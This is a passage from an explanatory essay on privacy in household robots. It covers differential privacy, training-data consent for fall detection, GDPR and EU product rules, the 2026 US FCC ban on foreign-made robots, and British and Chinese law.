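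A household robot's privacy protection should cover the home as a unit, including carers and grandchildren. The server can limit each home's update to a length of 1, however many frames went into it, and add noise to the total. If the noise has a typical size of 5 in each weight, averaging over 100 homes shrinks it to 0.05, which may still swamp what the model should learn. Averaging over 10,000 homes shrinks it to 0.0005. A large maker can therefore add enough noise for strong protection and still train a useful model, which a start-up with a few dozen customers can't do.

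The noise added for differential privacy also hides patterns found in only a few homes. Falls are rare, and an unusual fall, such as one between a commode and a wall, may appear in the data from only one home. Differential privacy is designed to obscure such examples, but they are the ones most needed to train a fall detector.

There seems to be no published measurement of how much a per-home privacy guarantee reduces a robot's performance on household chores. The nearest evidence comes from image recognition. In 2022 De and colleagues trained a model to sort small photographs into ten categories with a guarantee of ε = 8 per picture. It was right 81.4% of the time, compared with about 95% for ordinary training. Starting from a model already trained on public pictures narrows the gap considerably, and a robot maker would probably do that. But the 2022 guarantee covered single pictures, and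 protecting whole homes is harder.

### "Robots can't become capable without household recordings"

Part of this argument is sound. Robots need records of what a machine senses and how it moves in response, and the internet holds few of them. The law firm CMS explains in *Data Act and Physical AI* that companies have to produce such data in the real world, for example in training centres, with motion-capture suits or by filming cleaners. Of these methods, only filming cleaners involves anyone's home, and that home need not be a customer's.

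If Roborock's account is accurate, staged homes were enough to train its vacuum cleaners to recognise obstacles without any customers' pictures. A vacuum cleaner has to recognise only a few dozen kinds of object on a floor, whereas a humanoid that clears a kitchen has to recognise far more. Roborock still collects some data from customers through its *User Experience Improvement Program*, including how often and by what methods they clean.

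Simulation can produce millions of rooms cheaply and is good for practising movement, but it reproduces clutter, soft objects and liquids less well. Liu and colleagues mention the many existing recordings of people doing things as another source of training data, one that particularly suits humanoids because their bodies are similar to people's.

Training on data from some real homes does seem to help. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence described π0.5, a model that tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had never seen. Its training included about 400 hours of recordings from mobile robots in roughly 100 homes, plus a great deal of other data. With that many homes, it did nearly as well in a new home as a model that had trained there. The tasks were fairly simple, and the robot still failed often enough to need watching. Even so, the result weakens the case for recording every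 customer, because a company can recruit and pay 100 households.

Paid volunteers need better treatment than the Roomba testers received. They should know that people will look at the pictures, be able to see them before the pictures leave the house, and be able to withdraw them until a stated training date. Their visitors need a way to refuse to be recorded. In its *New Product Testing Program and Privacy Protection Statement*, Ecovacs promises to delete any data about minors that it collects by accident, but it has to find the child in the recordings first. Volunteers may also have tidier homes, or fewer disabilities, than the robot's future customers.

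Through local adaptation, a robot can learn much of what is specific to one house. The woman's robot can learn where her cups go and how she likes to be helped out of a chair, and store that knowledge on board. The maker has little use for it, because little of it would apply to the next customer.

The argument for training on real recordings is strongest for rare events such as falls. Young actors who drop onto a mat don't fall the way an 80-year-old does. In 2012 Bagalà and colleagues tested 13 published fall-detection methods for worn motion sensors on recordings of real falls. The methods caught 57% of them on average, far fewer than in tests with staged falls. Camera-based detectors may have the same weakness, and training them on recordings of real falls could save lives.

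That is a reason to ask permission for particular recordings, and a robot can ask after the event. It could keep the minute around a fall encrypted on board, reduce it to a moving outline of the body, and let the woman watch it a few days later, when she is no longer shaken. If the carer appears in the recording, the robot would need her agreement too. If either of them said no, or nobody answered within a month, the robot would destroy the encryption key.

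## What the law requires

No law requires a robot to delete a recording of someone's fall just because nobody agreed to it being kept. In the European Union, however, the robot's maker needs a lawful reason to keep the recording, and newer product rules govern how the robot protects it. The United States has laws that vary by state and, since July 2026, a ban on new robots that depends on where they are built.

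### Who is responsible for the woman's robot

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) places most of its duties on the *controller*, the person or organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. A *processor* handles data on a controller's behalf. A robot's manufacturer may be neither. If it never receives any data from the robots it sells, it may have no duties under the GDPR, which only encourages manufacturers to build products that controllers can use lawfully.

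The woman and her daughter are normally exempt, because the GDPR does not cover a "purely personal or household activity". In the *Ryneš* case of 2014, the EU's Court of Justice held that a man whose home security camera also filmed the public footpath could not rely on this exemption, so a family whose robot patrols the pavement would probably lose it too. The exemption may not cover using the robot to check how long the carer stays, since she is at work. It does not cover the company that runs the cloud service behind the family's app.

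A record of a fall is health data. Article 9 forbids the use of health data unless one of its exceptions applies, and the controller also needs an ordinary lawful basis under Article 6. The likely answers for the woman's robot depend on who is using it and for what:

| Use | Controller | Likely exception for health data |
|---|---|---|
| The robot alerts the daughter to a fall | The family, which is exempt | None needed |
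| A care provider puts the robot in residents' rooms | The provider, with the maker as its processor | Providing care, under professional secrecy |
| The robot sends an unconscious resident's details to an ambulance crew | The provider | Protecting her life |
| The maker trains its next detector on the recording | The maker | Her explicit consent |

The exception for protecting a person's life applies only when that person can't consent, so it can't justify daily monitoring. The care exception doesn't cover training a commercial product. The robot's maker needs explicit consent for that, and under the 2019 *Planet49* judgment, a box the company ticked in advance does not count as consent.

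These rules may change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, which would allow some use of sensitive data for training and running AI models, according to Wired-Gov's *EU simplification agenda*. The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that they want to keep the existing definition of personal data and make AI training simpler. They still have to negotiate with the European Parliament, so the current rules still apply as of December 2026.

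### What the defaults must be

Article 25 turns privacy by design into a legal duty. Its first part requires the controller to build in suitable protection, taking account of the state of the art, the cost and the risks. The second part concerns default settings, and it is more exact. Unless somebody changes the settings, the controller may use only the data necessary for each specific purpose. This limit covers four things, which for a fall detector could mean:

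- **Amount collected.** The robot uses coarse depth images in the bedroom and records no sound.
- **Extent of use.** It looks for falls and nothing else, and training is off.
- **Storage period.** It overwrites each frame at once and deletes alerts after a set time.
- **Accessibility.** Only people the woman has named receive alerts, and nobody can watch live video until she allows it.

The GDPR doesn't specify a camera resolution or a storage period in days, so a maker could defend different choices. Because the duty in Article 25 depends on the state of the art, those choices become harder to defend as research improves. A company that breaks Article 25 can be fined up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In 2023 the Irish authority fined TikTok €345 million, partly because it had made children's accounts public by default.

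A controller must also carry out an impact assessment before using data in a way that is likely to be high-risk. European regulators list nine warning signs, and two are usually enough to require an assessment. The woman's robot has at least four, namely health data, a vulnerable person, new technology and systematic monitoring. The assessment must describe the data flows, justify each as necessary, set out the risks to the people recorded and state what the controller will do about them. If a high risk remains, the controller must consult the regulator before launch. It does not have to publish the assessment, so buyers rarely see one.

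Under Article 17 of the GDPR, people can ask a controller to erase their data. The controller has a month to respond, or three in complicated cases, and must normally pass the request on to anyone it gave the data to, such as a labelling company. It can refuse if it needs the data for a legal claim, such as a family's lawsuit over a fall.

The carer and the grandchild have this right too, but the maker may not know which pictures show them. Under Article 11, a controller doesn't have to collect extra data just to identify people. This is sensible, because otherwise it would need a face template of the boy to delete his pictures. Trained models are a harder problem. In a 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board, which is made up of national regulators, said that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, and that a regulator could order a company to delete a model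 it had trained unlawfully.

### European product rules

The GDPR applies to whoever uses the data, whereas EU product law applies to whoever sells the robot. This is how the main rules stand on 5 December 2026:

| Law | Status | What it makes a robot maker build or do |
|---|---|---|
| Radio equipment security rules | In force since August 2025 | Access control, secure storage and secure updates |
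| Data Act | In force since September 2025; design duty covers robots put on the market after 12 September 2026 | A way for users to get the robot's data |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting since 11 September 2026; the rest from 11 December 2027 | Encryption, integrity checks, updates, permanent deletion |
| AI Act | Bans since February 2025; disclosure since August 2026; high-risk duties later | No emotion recognition at work; AI that people can recognise as AI |
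| Machinery Regulation | From 20 January 2027 | Safety controls that tampering can't corrupt |

The Cyber Resilience Act will change robots most. Makers will have to sell them without known exploitable flaws, encrypt data, protect commands and software from alteration, collect only the data the product needs, and let users permanently erase everything on it. They must also provide security updates for at least five years, unless the product is expected to be in use for less time. The Act treats cloud software as part of the product if the maker designed it and the product needs it to work, so the maker's assessment would have to cover a message broker like the one that exposed DJI's vacuum cleaners.

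Reporting is the only duty that already binds makers. A maker that learns of an actively exploited flaw has to warn the authorities within 24 hours and send details within 72 hours. "Actively exploited" means that a malicious actor has used the flaw, so the discoveries of Azdoufal and tokay0, who were testing their own vacuum cleaners, would probably not have counted. A maker could still have to report such discoveries as severe security incidents if they put important data at risk.

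Under the Data Act, the person who owns or rents a robot can obtain the data it generates, free of charge, and have the maker send them to another company. A woman could use this right to get her own fall records for her doctor. If a recording shows someone else, such as her carer, the maker may hand it over only if the GDPR allows this. The Act covers only data the maker can readily obtain, so it does not require the maker to keep frames that the robot would otherwise overwrite.

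A few provisions of the AI Act apply to home robots. The Act bans AI that infers people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The woman's house is the carer's workplace, so the carer's agency can't use the robot to rate the carer's patience. Makers also have to ensure that people know when they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious. This duty does not cover a guest who thinks the robot is acting alone while a remote operator watches, but the GDPR's duty to inform people does.

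Whether a fall detector is a medical device depends largely on the purpose its maker states. If it is a medical device that needs outside certification, its AI counts as high-risk, which brings duties such as risk management, record-keeping and checks on training data. In May 2026, negotiators for the Council and Parliament agreed to postpone those duties until August 2028 for AI built into products. Medical devices are exempt from the Cyber Resilience Act and the radio security rules because they have their own security requirements.

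### The American patchwork

The United States has no general federal privacy law. A product liability lawyer writing on Mondaq counts about 20 state privacy frameworks, none of them written for continuous recording, room mapping or guests who never consented. California's is among the strongest, with rights to see, delete and limit the use of sensitive data, but it applies only to businesses above certain thresholds, such as about $26.6 million in annual revenue. A start-up whose robots clean a few thousand kitchens could fall below all the thresholds and still hold thousands of hours of video.

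Some American rules set technical requirements. Since 2020 California has required connected devices to have reasonable security features. A device that people can log in to over the internet meets this requirement if it has a unique password or makes the user set a new one before first use. The federal rule on children's privacy, amended in 2025, forbids companies from keeping children's data indefinitely and now covers biometric identifiers. Illinois goes further than either on face and hand scans by letting people sue for fixed sums.

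The same lawyer says a homeowner's policy might pay if a robot injures a visitor, but probably wouldn't if the visitor sued over being recorded. Few owners are likely to think of this before they have visitors.

### The ban of July 2026

Most electronic devices need authorisation from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecommunications regulator, before anyone can import or sell them. The FCC keeps a Covered List of equipment that can't get this authorisation. On 28 July 2026 it added all "foreign-produced advanced robotic devices", on the instructions of a group of security agencies that the White House had convened.

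FCC (2026) gives two grounds for this. Dependence on foreign robots could disrupt the economy and national security, and networked robots create a cybersecurity risk because hostile actors could use their data "to surveil Americans" or take control of the robots. K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) lists the incidents the agencies cited, including the exposure of thousands of household robots in early 2026, which matches the DJI case; the Bluetooth takeover of Unitree's robots; and a reported back door in robot dogs.

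The ban, which news reports described as a ban on humanoids, covers any mobile ground robot that can work at a distance from its operator, weighs more than 4.4 pounds (2 kilograms) with its dock, and has a sensor, a network connection and software to control it. That includes robot vacuum cleaners and lawnmowers. It does not cover fixed industrial arms, drones, cars, or medical devices that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. A fall-detecting robot from Shenzhen might therefore avoid the ban if the FDA regulated it as a medical device.

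The FCC's Covered List includes advanced robotic devices produced in any foreign country, not only China. Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) explains that a robot counts as domestic if its maker builds it in the United States and American components make up more than 65% of the total component cost, rising to 75% in 2029. A robot with $4,000 of American components out of $6,000 in total is at 66.7%, so it would pass in 2028 and fail in 2029 even if its camera, software and servers stayed the same. Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* adds that the component test doesn't apply to commercial off-the-shelf products. If that is right, a consumer robot might pass just by being assembled in the United States, but Sidley's summary of the FCC's guidance mentions no such exception.

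Makers of foreign robots can ask the Department of War for an exemption until 1 January 2028. Morrison Foerster considers approval highly unlikely for a company that relies heavily on Chinese suppliers. According to the FCC's *Fact Sheet* (2026), shops can keep importing and selling every model that was already authorised, and owners can keep using theirs.

China reacted within two days. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning accused the US of protectionism and of "overstretching the concept of national security" (ChinaTechNews, *China fumes as US moves to restrict foreign-made robots, power inverters*, 2026). The commerce ministry demanded that the US withdraw the measures immediately and threatened to "resolutely retaliate" (Lee, *China warns of retaliation if US sticks with robot ban*, 2026). China has a lot to lose, since it holds about 85% of the world market for humanoids, by one estimate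 (ChinaTechNews, *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots*, 2026).

### "Barring foreign robots protects American homes"

Encryption, access checks and signed updates protect a household from outsiders, but a robot's maker that cooperates with its government can send a signed update that turns the microphone on. A 2017 Chinese law requires organisations to support state intelligence work. An American family with a Chinese robot would have little chance of learning about an order to send such an update, or of challenging it, and a security certificate for the robot would not reveal it.

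The worry about surveillance concerns who controls the software and servers, but the ban depends on where the robot was built. A Chinese company could assemble robots in Ohio from mostly American parts, run them from servers in Shenzhen and stay off the list. A Californian company that keeps its data in California but builds in Taiwan is on it. Sidley notes that the closest earlier rule, for connected cars, depends on links to China or Russia. A similar test for robots, covering who holds the update keys and where the servers are, would fit the worry much better.

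The ban also does not cover robots already on sale. Sehgal, of the security company BreachLock, says that authorised devices have the same remote access and depend on the same kind of updates as those on the new list, and calls the ban "a procurement policy dressed up as a security measure" (ClearanceJobs, 2026). The ban may protect more people as old models disappear, but a robot sold in 2027 under an existing authorisation could still be in someone's home in 2035.

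The exemption process does not check how a robot handles data either. In Consumer Reports' *What the FCC Ban on Foreign-Made Robot Vacuums Means for U.S. Consumers*, the privacy specialist Justin Stewart says applicants must describe their corporate structure, suppliers and plans for American factories, but face "not one question about encryption, or authentication", or about what happens to data when an owner sells the robot.

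The ban could have made existing robots less secure. Under the FCC's rules, a listed device can't receive changes that need the regulator's permission, and Sidley says this would have blocked even small security patches. The FCC waived the restriction on the same day, but only for software and only until 1 January 2029 unless it extends the date. By then, European law will require at least five years of updates for most new robots, so in 2030 a maker might have to fix a flaw in France that it isn't allowed to fix in the United States. Hardware changes need separate permission. The FCC granted the first such waiver for a robot in October 2026, according to Wiley's *Covered List Roundup* (2026). K&L Gates reports another proposal that would cut the number of foreign robots a company may import for research and development from 4,000 to 40, which could leave researchers with fewer machines to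 test.

Some of the worst known cases, such as the Shark certificate flaw and the leaked Roomba pictures, involved American companies. The ban may well reduce America's dependence on Chinese factories, which was the first reason given for it, but rules on access, storage and updates would do more to protect a family's recordings.

### Britain and China

Britain kept its own version of the GDPR, including Article 25. Since April 2024 it has also applied three rules to consumer products that can connect to the internet or a network. A maker may not use the same default password on every device, must publish a way to report flaws, and must state how long it will provide security updates. The last rule sets no minimum period, so a maker can comply by promising only a few months. The rules are easy to check and easy to satisfy. Their definition of a password excludes cryptographic keys, so the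 identical Bluetooth keys in Unitree's robots would probably not have broken the first rule. The missing permission checks at DJI and SharkNinja would not have broken any of the three.

China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, resembles the GDPR. It requires data minimisation, impact assessments and separate consent for sensitive information, which includes faces, health, movements and anything about children under 14. Its rule for public places is unusually strict. Cameras there may collect images only where public security requires it, with clear signs, and any other use needs each person's separate consent. Taken literally, this rule would bar a company from training its next model on a delivery robot's recordings of passers-by unless each of them consented. Like the GDPR, the law exempts households.

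### What regulators have actually done

Regulators have rarely punished a robot maker over privacy, and the cases they have brought mostly concern toys. In December 2017 the French data protection authority, CNIL, gave the maker of a doll and a small talking robot called i-Que two months to secure them. Its inspectors had found that anyone within nine metres could connect a phone to the toys over Bluetooth, without entering a code or pressing a button, and listen to the children. Eight years later, Unitree's much stronger robots had a similar weakness.

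In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acted against Apitor, a Chinese maker of programmable robot toys. It alleged that Apitor's app let another Chinese company collect children's precise locations without their parents' consent. The settlement included a $500,000 penalty, which the FTC suspended because Apitor couldn't pay it.

There appears to be no published GDPR fine against a maker of household robots. This may be because regulators act mostly on complaints, and a bystander who doesn't know that a robot photographed her won't complain. Many makers also have their European headquarters in a different country from the person affected, which slows cases down. Private plaintiffs brought the Illinois lawsuits over delivery robots, and so far they have been more willing than regulators to test privacy laws against robots.

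### Goals without tests

Engineers who want to comply complain that the law sets aims but gives no way to measure them. Fan and colleagues write that privacy laws offer "limited operational guidance" to designers of robots, because they don't address each stage from instruction to movement. Their own paper misapplies the GDPR in its table of privacy levels, which labels a robot filming in full colour in a park as "Not subject to the GDPR". The regulation has no exception for parks, and the robot's operator would need a lawful basis for filming every recognisable face.

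Anguk Law's *From Privacy by Design to Governance by Design* (2026) makes a deeper objection, which is that a general-purpose robot can't always tell in advance what information it needs. A self-driving car has one purpose, so a regulator can ask whether a given camera frame serves it. A humanoid may be a carer, a teacher and a shopping assistant in one afternoon. If its owner asks for a reminder to call the doctor and adds that her antidepressants aren't working, the robot has to understand the second remark before it can tell that the reminder doesn't need it. The essay concludes that a separate program should check each decision as it happens. That is reasonable for storing and repeating information, but the objection weakens the case for limiting sensors less than it seems to, because a maker knows in advance that no reminder needs a camera in the bathroom.

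The usual reply to the engineers is that technical standards supply the tests. The European standard EN 18031 does this in some detail for radio equipment. For each protection, such as access control or secure updates, the maker answers questions about whether the device needs it. A tester then checks that the protection exists and tries to get round it. A maker that meets the standard can normally presume it has met the legal requirement. But when the European Commission recognised EN 18031 in January 2025, it withheld that presumption from products that let users go without a password, because it judged the standard too weak on this point.

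Standards work best for questions with a yes or no answer, such as whether two robots share a key. They cover only the parts of a system that are tested, as DJI found when a stranger was able to control its certified vacuum cleaner through a server. The Cyber Resilience Act extends the requirements to the maker's cloud software, but standards bodies have until October 2027 to finish the last of the standards it needs, only weeks before makers have to comply.

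No standard yet sets the image resolution a fall detector needs, and a single figure would soon be out of date. A regulator could instead require the manufacturer to test how well its detector works at different resolutions. If very low-resolution images worked almost as well as sharp ones, as they did in the navigation trials, the manufacturer would have to explain under Article 25 why the small improvement justified capturing clear images of someone's bedroom.
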